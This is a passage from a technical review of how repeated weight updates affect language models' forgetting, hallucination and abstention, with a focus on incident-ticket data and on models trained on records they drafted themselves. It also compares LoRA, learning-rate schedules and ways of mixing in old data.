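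Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021) measured such forgetting in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*. They trained T5, a 737-million-parameter model, on recent news. Its accuracy on facts that cannot change, such as birthplaces, fell from 24.2% to 12.9%, while its accuracy on facts that had changed rose from 1.6% to 10.2%. With a smaller set of news articles, accuracy on the unchanging facts was down to 9.7% after the first of two successive updates and 9.4% after the second, compared with 11.9% when the model saw all the articles in one update. Neither team measured abstention.

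### Eleven years of web text

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a far longer test in *TiC-LM*. They used 114 monthly snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages, covering May 2013 to July 2024. The pool contains 2.9 trillion tokens, and each main run used 220 or 440 billion of them. The models, which had 1 or 3 billion parameters, started with 110 billion tokens from the first month and then went through 113 monthly updates. The team ran over 150 experiments to compare ways of updating. They also retrained a model from scratch seven times, at points about two years apart in the data.

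They scored each model by

Rᵢⱼ = log PPLᵢⱼ − log PPL*ⱼ,

where PPLᵢⱼ is the perplexity, on text from month *j*, of the model updated through month *i*. PPL*ⱼ is the perplexity on the same text of a model retrained on everything up to July 2024. A score of 0.01 means a perplexity about 1% higher than the retrained model's. Scores on months later than a model's data reflect staleness, and scores on earlier months reflect forgetting. The table gives averages for the 3-billion-parameter models. The updated ones used 440 billion tokens.

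| Text | Later months, no replay | Earlier months, no replay | Earlier months, half replay | Earlier months, retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.145 | 0.082 | 0.007 | −0.003 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.000 | −0.025 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 0.142 | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
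| PyTorch documentation | 0.175 | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| Unchanged Wikipedia passages | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.013 |

Without replay, perplexity on older web pages was about 8.5% higher than the fully retrained model's. Drawing half of each month's tokens from earlier months closed nearly all of that gap. Lacking newer text raised perplexity more than forgetting older text did. On pages from months it had not yet trained on, the model without replay had a perplexity about 16% higher. The exception was mathematics, which changes slowly, so forgetting older text did more harm than lacking recent text, which had little effect.

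Replay made models worse in fast-moving subjects. It helped with the documentation of NumPy, a programming library, but hurt with that of PyTorch, a much newer one. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replay used part of each month's training on pages from before it existed. The model without replay did better even on the documentation of earlier PyTorch versions.

The Wikipedia row comes closest to testing whether updates damage old facts, because it measures how well the model predicts names in passages that did not change. Forgetting there was mild even without replay. Performance on a given month's passages often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's snapshot, probably because later web pages repeated the same facts.

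Updating with replay also used fewer training tokens than repeated retraining. With half replay and a learning rate that shrank from month to month, the updated model roughly matched the series of retrained models on older web pages and beat it on current ones. It used 440 billion tokens, while the seven retrainings used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many. But the last retraining alone used only 220 billion tokens, and its model scored 50.6% on a set of 22 general tasks, ahead of the updated models (48.8–50.1%). A team that needs only one current model may therefore do better to retrain once, though updating is the better choice if it needs a fresh model every month.

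Li and colleagues looked for versions of their dated tests that would measure accuracy, but found the results too noisy at this scale. They did not count abstentions or wrong answers about dated facts. An 8.5% rise in perplexity could mean that a model makes more false statements about the past, or only that it is less familiar with how old web pages were laid out.

### An update without catastrophic forgetting

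Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) directly tested answers to questions in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs: Knowledge Updates Without Catastrophic Forgetting*. Continued pretraining means further training on whole documents with the same next-token objective as the original pretraining.

The team updated six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma families. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages filtered from Common Crawl. Five of the models had a cutoff of December 2023, and their new text ran from March 2024 to June 2025. Gemma's began in mid-August 2024. The main version of the new text contained 6 billion tokens.

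The questions came from Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from each day's news. About 25,000 questions covered events before the December 2023 cutoff, and 9,700 covered later events. Frozen models do worse on questions about events after their cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, correctly answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions about events before its own cutoff and 61% of those about later events.

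The table shows how much each update changed the macro-F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model gains nothing by favouring the most common one. The last column covers another set of questions, drawn from pages published after the training text ended.

| Model | Original training tokens per parameter | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Events after the new text ended |
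|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 555 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Average | | +0.027 | +0.043 | +0.028 |

On average, the models got better at questions about both the past and recent events. One model got worse, but its score fell by only 0.01, and scores varied by up to 0.015 when the team repeated two of the runs. That model had been trained on by far the most text for its size before the update. This fits the idea that heavily trained small models have little spare capacity, but with six models the correlation was not statistically significant.

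General abilities also held up. Average accuracy over 13 standard benchmarks stayed within one point of the original for every model, though some individual scores changed more. OLMo 2 1B gained 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and lost 7 on CommonsenseQA.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from new knowledge. The models also improved by 0.028 on events that happened after their new training text ended, which they cannot have read about. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains are not simple memorisation. But it also suggests that much of the 0.043 gain on recent events came from something more general, such as familiarity with the period's people and issues or better handling of the question format.

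### Old answers lost behind a stable average

A stable average can also hide forgetting. Llama 3.1 8B's score on older true-or-false questions hardly moved, but 8.5% of those questions went from right to wrong, while 8.2% went from wrong to right. The model had started with 74% right, so it lost about one in nine of its correct answers. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, since random guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right. On older multiple-choice questions, where guesses are less likely to be right, 3.7% went from right to wrong and 4.8% went from wrong to right.

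Across 191 comparisons covering different models, learning rates and methods, gains and losses rose together:

share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 0.025.

On this line, an update that corrects 10% of the answers would make 8.5% wrong that had been right, for a net gain of 1.5 points, and one that corrects 20% would make 14.5% wrong. The exact figures may be unreliable. For OLMo 2 7B, the counts of changed answers imply a gain of 16.7 points on older true-or-false questions, but the accuracies published in the same paper rise by only 7 points, from 62% to 69%.

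The subtitle's claim therefore holds for net accuracy, but not for each fact. The tests also required models to choose from given answers, so a model that lost a correct answer had to give a wrong one, and the team did not measure abstention. This format may also overstate a model's accuracy. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites earlier work in which models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words.

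### The training conditions behind the result

Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of net forgetting mainly to overlap between old and new web pages. Only about 30–40% of the URLs in each crawl were new to Common Crawl. The rest had been crawled before, and only some of those pages had changed. Training on a new crawl therefore unintentionally replays a good deal of old material.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the team did not train on a version of the data without the revisited pages. They argue that nobody could build a truly separate version for most models because the original training data is secret. The *TiC-LM* experiments also complicate the explanation. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, so their monthly data also contained revisited pages, yet their models still forgot older web text when trained without deliberate replay.

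Differences in time span and measurement help reconcile the two results. Li and colleagues covered eleven years, over which many pages disappear or change, while the newer updates covered less than a year and a half. Changes in style and layout also affect perplexity on general web text. On unchanged Wikipedia passages, where perplexity more closely measured factual knowledge, the loss without replay was less than a third as large.

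Öncel and colleagues also ran three successive updates on Llama 3.2 3B, each with six months of text. The table gives macro-F1.

| Questions about events in | Original model | After early 2024 text | After late 2024 text | After early 2025 text | All text in one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| Early 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
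| Late 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.554 |
| Early 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.591 |

After three rounds, the model did as well on the oldest questions as it had before any update, and about as well overall as after one combined update. The last round lowered its score on the oldest questions by 0.015, but three rounds on one model are too few to tell whether this is noise or the start of a decline. The bottom row again suggests that much of the gain was general, since training on text from early 2024 brought 0.059 of the eventual 0.082 improvement on events from early 2025, which had not happened when that text was written.

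Other conditions were favourable too. The 6 billion tokens covered many subjects, and the model normally trained on each document once. The team tried several learning rates for each model and reported the best. The highest rate lowered Gemma's score on older multiple-choice questions from 0.38 to 0.33. In the two models tested, the gains remained after SFT on general instructions, so developers can update a base model first and then train it to follow instructions.

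### Tests that do not expire

Questions about real events soon stop working as a test of updating, because newer models have already been trained on the news. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing plausible events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as elections, typhoons and a World Cup. No current model can have been trained on these events, and the researchers can move the dates forward as those years approach.

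The other common solution is to change true facts into false ones, for example by teaching a model that the United Kingdom is part of Oceania. Such edits conflict with much of what the model learned in training. "United Kingdom" and "Europe" appear together in 120,340 Wikipedia articles. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 17.86% of related questions correctly after such edits. The main text attributes this figure to fine-tuning, but according to the appendix, the team placed the edited facts in the prompt, so the figure is weak evidence about the effects of changing the weights.

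In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues taught 100 false facts to Llama 3.1 8B, then asked it questions whose correct answers had not changed, about the same or similar things. It answered 10% of them correctly, compared with 54% for a version trained without the false facts. When the team also trained the model on examples of facts that should stay the same, accuracy was 52%, and the model learned the false facts at least as well.

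Experiments that overwrite well-known truths may therefore exaggerate the damage from ordinary updates. This may apply to the chain of twenty invented facts that O'Neill and colleagues taught. A change of owner in an incident update also replaces an older fact, but that fact is connected to far fewer other facts than a country's location is.

Zheng and colleagues measured abstention on 258 unanswerable questions about invented future events. When Llama learned 542 new facts by training only on data about the events, its abstention rate fell from 81% to 69%. When half of the training data was general examples of preferred and rejected answers, the rate was 83%. The same mixture helped Olmo 3 7B less. Its abstention rate fell from 77% to 63% without the general examples and to 66% with them. Gemma 3 4B abstained more often after training with either dataset. The researchers trained the models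 on all the facts at once and say they have not tested successive updates.

### From web pages to incident tickets

The encouraging results come from continued pretraining on large, mixed text, while the severe losses in earlier sections mostly came from SFT on narrow sets of questions and answers. This difference matters because a broad crawl restates old facts in many contexts, while a file of question-answer pairs about new services leaves them out unless someone adds them. Training on such a file also often repeats each pair many times in the same format.

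Incident data are closer to the narrow case. The largest training set in Ahmed and colleagues' work at Microsoft had 35,820 root causes. If each ticket were 300 tokens long, that would be about 11 million tokens, less than 1/500 of the 6 billion in the web update. Tickets provide some replay, since about three quarters of the incidents in the RCACopilot data belonged to a root-cause category that had occurred before. But a service that runs without trouble for a year generates no tickets, so the new data would not repeat who owns it or what it depends on.

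The right amount of old data will also vary within a company. Old tickets about a long-lived database may be as useful as old pages about NumPy, but tickets about a service that engineers have since rewritten could take up training time and teach the model outdated causes of problems.

Attaching dates to facts can help a model retain past facts without confusing them with current ones. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes further training of Gemma 2 9B on facts that change from year to year, such as the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur. Some questions named a year and covered the whole history, while others omitted the year and covered only recent years. When the researchers later overwrote 170 facts, replaying the historical material preserved the model's knowledge of the past. An incident team could likewise train on both "who owned this service in March 2025?" and "who owns this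 service?", so that the model can learn the new owner without forgetting the old one.

None of these studies updated a language model repeatedly on tickets, logs or other operational records, although changing data is a familiar problem in that field. *LLM-based event log analysis techniques* (2025), a survey, describes how a change in log format can make a model mistake normal entries for faults. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compares monthly retraining with retraining only when the data change, but it tests models that forecast computing capacity, not language models. The language models updated in these studies had at most 9 billion parameters, and Öncel and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results hold for frontier models.

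## Training on records the model helped to write

The models in the web updates learned mostly from text that people had written. An incident model may not, because the company that deploys it will probably let it draft summaries and diagnoses. Those drafts go into the records, and the next update trains the model on them, including any errors that reviewers missed.

### One false cause, two updates

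In this invented example, a service called invoice-export starts timing out, and the model writes a draft attributing the timeouts to an expired certificate. The real cause is a database connection limit set too low. An engineer restarts the service, which frees the connections, and the timeouts stop. Nobody checks the certificate, and the engineer approves the draft.

The next update trains on that ticket. The model may have given the certificate a probability of only 30%, but the cause is recorded in the ticket as fact, so fine-tuning pushes the probability towards 100%. The training loss is the same whether an engineer or the model wrote the sentence. Over the following month, four similar services time out, and the model lists the certificate as the cause each time. Engineers investigate two of these cases and correct them. They close the other two after a restart, and the second update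 trains on both. The archive now holds three tickets with a certificate listed as the cause. They look like independent findings, but all three result from one guess.

Whether such an error spreads depends on how many new drafts repeat it and how many of those pass review. One false ticket led to four false drafts, and two passed, so the number of false tickets doubled in the second cycle. Even if the engineers had caught three of the four, the number would have stayed the same.

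A model can also repeat an old error without any training if the error is in its prompt. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had one model insert unconfirmed diagnoses into hospital records, then asked other models to summarise each patient's stay. In the main model tested, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the insertion caused the diagnosis to appear in 24.6% of summaries if it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% if it rarely does. The summaries nearly always described the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed, and standard quality scores did not reflect the change. So if an incident model also has old tickets in its prompt, a repeated error doesn't prove that the model learned it from an update.

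### False statements behind correct answers

Training can also teach a model its own errors. The most direct evidence comes from Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They studied the reasoning that models write before answering a question, and trained the models with reinforcement learning instead of SFT.

The experiments used six open models: four from the Qwen3 family, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and two from the Olmo family, with 7 billion each. The questions came from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a collection of stories and articles that the models first learned through further pre-training. For each training question (3,609 per dataset), the model wrote eight attempts, each with reasoning and a final answer. The training method, GRPO, compares the rewards of the eight attempts and makes those with higher rewards more probable.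 The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the reasoning. In the paper's illustration, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts the claim, and still earns the full reward for naming Everest as the answer.

For each question, GPT-4.1-mini looked for a false statement in one randomly chosen correct attempt, checking it against the story or the web. It then turned the statement into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options. The researchers put this question to copies of the model saved during training. The score for a false statement *h* is

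m(h) = (average of *a* over copies saved after the model trained on *h*) − (*a* for the last copy saved before),

where *a* is 1 if the copy picks the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. If the last earlier copy did not pick it and three of four later copies did, the score is 0.75. Averaged over all statements, models and both datasets, recall rose by 4.83 percentage points. For false statements on questions kept out of training, which received no training signal, it rose by 0.17.

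The table gives average changes in points across the six models. The abstention columns come from a version of the test in which "None of the above" replaced one of the other options.

| Source of the false statement | Recall, QuALITY | Recall, TriviaQA | Abstention, QuALITY | Abstention, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind a rewarded correct answer | +5.7 | +4.0 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| Questions kept out of training | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.2 |
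| Reasoning behind a wrong answer | −0.2 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +5.5 |

The bottom row is good evidence that the reward caused the learning. When a false statement led to a wrong answer, training generally did not strengthen it, and the models became more willing to reject it.

Retracting an error made almost no difference on TriviaQA, where the scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. This is probably because the reward applies to the whole attempt, so training makes both the false sentence and the retraction after it more probable, and the test question is only about the false sentence.

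Models learned errors most strongly on hard questions, possibly because of how GRPO weights rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's spread. With rewards of 1 and 0, a single correct attempt out of eight gets a weight of about 2.6, while each correct attempt gets about 0.4 when seven of the eight are correct. A lucky answer to a hard question therefore reinforces all the text that led to it, including any errors.

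For rewarded statements, the share of "None of the above" answers fell by 7.23 points on average. Choosing "None of the above" is a narrower kind of abstention than admitting ignorance. The drop also differs from the loss of abstention through SFT described earlier, because here the models became less likely to reject particular false statements.

These figures don't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary answers. Before training on the false statement, the models already picked it 74% of the time on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA, partly because the correct answer was usually not among the options. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this and treat only the change as meaningful. In a check closer to free writing, they measured how likely the model was to produce each false statement after the original question. This probability rose sharply after training on rewarded statements, with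 no comparable rise for the others.

The effect also lasted, with recall staying roughly level through a second pass over the training questions. A mild KL penalty for departing from the original model lowered the QuALITY score by only 0.52 points.

When a repair works, the whole ticket counts as correct, including any wrong explanation in it, much like a rewarded answer. Many tickets also record suspicions that engineers later ruled out. SFT has no low-scoring attempts to make such errors less likely, but it also lacks the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. It is therefore unknown how strongly SFT on tickets would teach these errors.

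### Model collapse and the reply to it

Concern about models learning from their own output began with web text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) defined model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Rare cases disappear first, and later generations produce less and less varied text.

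A rare cause can disappear from the records by chance alone. If a cause has probability *q* and the model drafts *M* reports, the chance that none of them includes the cause is (1 − q)^M. For a cause behind one incident in 500, that chance is about 37% over 500 drafts. If the cause is missing and the next model learns only from those drafts, neither that model nor its successors will have an example of it.

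To test this on a language model, the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text, which was 34 after training on the original data, worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

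Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most such experiments throw away the old data, whereas real archives keep it. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Loss on test stories rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to all the earlier data.

They also proved a version of this for linear models. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, round *i* adds only 1/i² as much as the first round, because its data make up a shrinking part of the total:

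1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … < π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

After twelve rounds, replacement gives twelve times the first round's error, and accumulation less than 1.6 times.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same contrast in supervised fine-tuning of Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They also tried a practice that takes less compute, in which the archive keeps growing but each model trains on a fixed-size sample of it. Results worsened more than when models trained on the whole archive, then usually levelled off. Adding a little generated text helped when real data were scarce, but any amount raised the test loss when real data were plentiful.

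Some researchers dispute that accumulation solves the problem. *Position* (2025), a paper about the meaning of model collapse, quotes the view that collapse "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data". The two sides partly use different standards. A model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on real data even if it doesn't get worse every round, and both comparisons matter to an incident team.

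These results mostly concern how well models predict text, a measure that can miss factual errors. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and tested it on five school and general-knowledge subjects. Accuracy fell while the answers still looked well formed. When the model had generated half the training text, it answered one question about Indian religion correctly with 95% probability in the second generation, but gave a wrong answer with 98% probability by the eleventh. Accuracy also fell, but later, when the model had generated only a quarter of the text. The study tested one small model with 100 questions per subject. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, describes the evidence on how severe collapse is as fragmented.

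### A test on medical records

The closest test of training a model on records it helped to write comes from medicine. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write radiology reports from 9,781 chest X-rays. Each new generation was trained on the same real X-rays, paired only with reports written by the previous generation. After four generations, the share of reports with "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality had risen from 13.3% to 40.3%.

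The model continued to report nonexistent findings at a rate near 20%, so the growing harm was its omission of real ones. The paper counts only invented findings as hallucinations, but a false all-clear is also a false statement presented as fact. The equivalent in incident work would be a model that blames every outage on a few familiar causes, which a team could miss if it counted only invented causes.

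The published labels may be unreliable. According to one analysis, 95% of the final reports identified a collapsed lung, and according to another, 95% called the X-ray normal. A program that counted phrases like "no collapsed lung" as findings could produce both numbers, though the paper doesn't give this explanation. The physicians' judgements are easier to interpret. Two of them corrected 100 discharge summaries from a separate experiment, and had to change 57% of the text from a model trained on real summaries and about 88% from the third and fourth generations.

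Keeping some real reports in the training data greatly limited the rise in perplexity in a test with GPT-2, a small older model. Perplexity on real radiology reports started at about 5.4. After four generations it was 211.5 with no real reports in the training data, 8.2 with a quarter and 6.2 with three quarters. Real reports did less to preserve variety. In a related comparison, the model trained on a quarter real reports used only 43 different words, or 93 if the team first filtered out the generated reports least like real ones.

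Every generation in these medical experiments restarted from the original model, so the experiments show what polluted data can do, but not the damage that may build up over a chain of updates. *SIGMA* (2026) also restarted from the same base model each time, and found that the output narrowed mildly but steadily over 50 generations. An incident team would usually start from the previous update's weights and train on a mixture of human and model text. None of these studies tested that combination on operational records or measured how many false causes get past engineers, so the size of the risk is unknown. The evidence is still strong enough to justify some precautions that take little effort.

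### Keeping the records usable

A team can only control how much model text enters training if it knows which passages a model wrote. For medical records, He and colleagues recommend permanent tags on AI-generated content. A tag on the whole ticket is too coarse when an engineer has rewritten one sentence of a draft, so the system should save the original draft, the model version and the edits. If a recorded cause turns out to be false, engineers can then look for drafts by models that trained on it. Tags also let a team keep unchecked drafts out of the data while still using self-generated replay, in which a model trains on its own text to preserve its earlier behaviour.

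An engineer can approve a draft without confirming the cause it gives. In the invented example, the engineer knew that the restart had worked but had no evidence about the certificate. The engineer could have checked the cause by looking up the certificate's expiry date, or by raising the connection limit and seeing whether the timeouts stopped. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* supports this kind of outside check, since it finds that retraining on generated data does not cause collapse if a human or a better model verifies the data.

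Letting the model filter its own drafts by confidence takes less work. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* argues from theory that this can work. Confidence seems a poor way to check root causes, though, because a model that has already trained on a false cause may assign it high confidence, as Gemma 3 did with its wrong answer about religion.

Training only on confirmed causes would also remove the unexplained incidents, which are useful examples of when to abstain. The team can keep those tickets if it replaces the guessed cause with a statement that the cause is unknown. It should also remove suspected causes that were later ruled out from the answers the model learns to reproduce, because retraction helped so little in the reinforcement learning experiments.

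Every update needs a fixed share of human-written cases. Suppose an archive starts with 10,000 of them and gains 1,000 model-drafted tickets a month. After a year, a random sample would be only 45% human-written, and the share would keep falling. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share of real data fails in the long run, and that, in a simple statistical model, a constant share does better for the same total amount. Old tickets also go out of date, so the team can't keep relying on the original 10,000. It could ask engineers to write up some new incidents each month, both routine and unusual, before they see the model's draft.

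## Choosing how to update the weights

An engineer updating a model must choose the training examples, the learning rate, when to stop and which weights can change. The engineer must also decide how to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, and whether to start from last month's model or the original. Most experiments vary one of these choices in a single update, so they are better evidence about each choice than about combinations.

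### Which examples to include

Some updates don't need to teach the model new facts. For example, a team may only want the model to write diagnoses in a standard format, with current facts coming from another source. The team can then train on facts the model already knows. In the single-update experiments, this did little harm to the model's knowledge of well-known facts.

When an update does have to teach facts, a few examples of each may not be enough. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the contents of 128 Japanese entertainment news articles, all published after the model's training data ended. Another model wrote 200 paraphrases and 50 question-answer pairs for each article. Training then had three stages:

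- next-token training on the paraphrases
- SFT on the question-answer pairs
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one

The preferred answer came from the article, and the rejected one was the model's own answer after SFT. The team ran the whole cycle seven times over the same articles.

Accuracy on newly written questions about the articles rose from 2% to a peak of 68%. With 500 question-answer pairs per article instead of 50, it reached 82% after two cycles. SFT alone reached 26% after seven cycles, and leaving out any one of the three stages gave a best score of 46% or lower. Cutting the question-answer pairs to a tenth lowered the best score to 49%, while cutting the paraphrases to a tenth lowered it to 63%. Each score comes from 100 questions, so differences of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance.

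The 82% probably overstates how flexibly the model could use what it learned. The articles were short, with longer ones cut to about 500 characters, and a single model wrote both the training and test questions. With 500 training questions on such a short text, most test questions must closely resemble a training question.

Yamamoto and Kawahara included DPO to suppress hallucination, and it seems to have helped on the new articles. From the second cycle on, accuracy fell during each round of SFT and rose again during DPO. In the fifth cycle, it fell from 62% to 34% during SFT, then rose to 71% during DPO. One test question asked which three songs by the singer Fujii Kaze topped a chart. After SFT, the model named the right songs but added that one of them had been first in Thailand for six consecutive weeks, which was not in the article. After DPO, it gave only the songs and their positions.

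This is a narrow test of hallucination. A language model judged whether each answer was accurate and consistent with the article, and the researchers did not ask about older facts or things the model could not know. The average score on a general Japanese benchmark fell from 4.42 to 3.81 over the seven cycles, which Yamamoto and Kawahara describe as minimal degradation. An incident team could copy the DPO stage, but it would need its own tests of old facts and abstention.

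### When to stop and how fast to learn

Early stopping protected old facts in some models, but one small model was damaged before it learned the new material, so stopping early would not have helped. Engineers can also limit damage through the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

In Marek and colleagues' experiments with 6-million-parameter models, fine-tuning at a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but took more steps to reach the same performance on new text. Below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps with no further benefit. Mixing in text like the model's original training data allowed a high rate with little forgetting.

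Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proposed adjusting the rate throughout training. They started from a bound on how much one step can increase the model's loss on old tasks:

increase in old-task loss at step i ≤ C₁ηᵢ√Lᵢ + C₂ηᵢ²Lᵢ

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate, Lᵢ is the loss on the current batch of training examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. A batch that the model predicts badly can produce a large change in the weights, and a large change can disturb old answers. To keep the main term of the bound steady, the rate should fall as the loss rises:

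ηᵢ = min( η_base / √(L̄ᵢ + ε), η_max )

L̄ᵢ is a running average of recent losses, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and η_max caps the learning rate. The model trains at half the base rate when the average loss is 4 and at twice the base rate when it is 0.25, unless the cap applies.

The team called this schedule FINCH. One test used TOFU, the set of facts about 200 invented authors that also appeared in the SEAT experiment on abstention. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The first column shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these authors, which was 53.5% before training. The other columns show changes, in points, from the original model.

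| Method | New facts (%) | Four general benchmarks | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | −13.9 | −9.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | −16.4 | −4.3 |
| Skipping the hardest tokens | 53.8 | +0.6 | −0.7 | +3.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | −2.6 | +3.3 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers a true answer to a common misconception. In HaluEval, the model sees a question with a correct and a hallucinated answer and has to identify the hallucinated one. FINCH preserved this ability, but a model that can identify a false answer when shown the true one may still produce the same false answer when it responds without answers to compare. Skipping hard tokens also preserved the ability, but the model learned almost nothing new.

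Simply using a small learning rate was much less effective. The model scored 65.8% on the new facts and still lost 1.5 points on the general benchmarks. Even with FINCH, the model's stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, worsened by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 after ordinary SFT.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind FINCH covers a simpler training algorithm than the one they used in their experiments. The theory also assumes that the risk is greatest while the loss is high. But in some of the earlier experiments, models lost old facts late in training, when the loss was falling and FINCH would be raising the learning rate. FINCH may therefore protect general abilities better than it protects old facts similar to the new ones. The team did not test this.

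### Which weights to train

Freezing part of the network lets a team teach a model a format without first separating known from unknown facts in the training data. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on a mixture of known and unknown facts. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts. Its accuracy on the held-out known facts was 93.1%, compared with 78.0% after supervised fine-tuning of all the weights.

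When the team trained other parts of the network, held-out accuracy fell as the model learned more new facts, so accuracy probably doesn't depend on the attention layers themselves. Training one set of matrices in the feed-forward layers taught the model 8.6% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 91.8%. Training the other two sets taught it 24.2% and left accuracy at 88.3%.

Training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting in larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, according to an appendix to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. The researchers had to restrict training to one type of matrix within the block. An engineer can check whether a freeze is working by asking the model about facts that appear only in the new data. If it starts answering correctly, it is learning facts and may be losing others.

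Kaplan and colleagues did not measure abstention, so a team that freezes weights this way should still include examples of admitting ignorance.

#### The disagreement over LoRA

LoRA is the most common way to restrict an update, and researchers disagree about whether it reduces forgetting. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that it does. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20 billion tokens, mostly Python code, and measured forgetting as the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. The average was 54.5% after full fine-tuning and 61.7% after LoRA with a rank of 256. The LoRA model also learned less, solving 22.4% of a set of programming problems compared with 26.3% for the fully fine-tuned model.

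Learning less does not fully explain why LoRA forgets less. In a separate experiment on about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, rank-256 LoRA solved as many problems as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. On mathematics, though, rank-256 LoRA forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting better.

Marek and colleagues got the opposite result in a very different set-up, where LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

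| | Biderman and colleagues | Marek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Trained from scratch, 205 million parameters |
| New material | Code or mathematics, up to 20 billion tokens | Mathematical web text, 10 million tokens, repeated |
| Learning rate | The best of several for each method | 0.00001 for every method |
| Measure of forgetting | Multiple-choice tests | Loss on the original kind of training text |

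The learning rate is a likely reason for the disagreement, because Biderman and colleagues found LoRA very sensitive to it and tuned it separately for each method. A rate low enough to protect a fully fine-tuned model may work poorly for LoRA. The two teams also used different measures, and a model can get worse at predicting web text without choosing more wrong answers on a test. Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

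Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when the two performed equally well on the new task. But it forgot more at high learning rates. A poor choice of α, the factor that scales LoRA's contribution, also increased its forgetting. Marek and colleagues used a low learning rate, so a high one can't explain their result.

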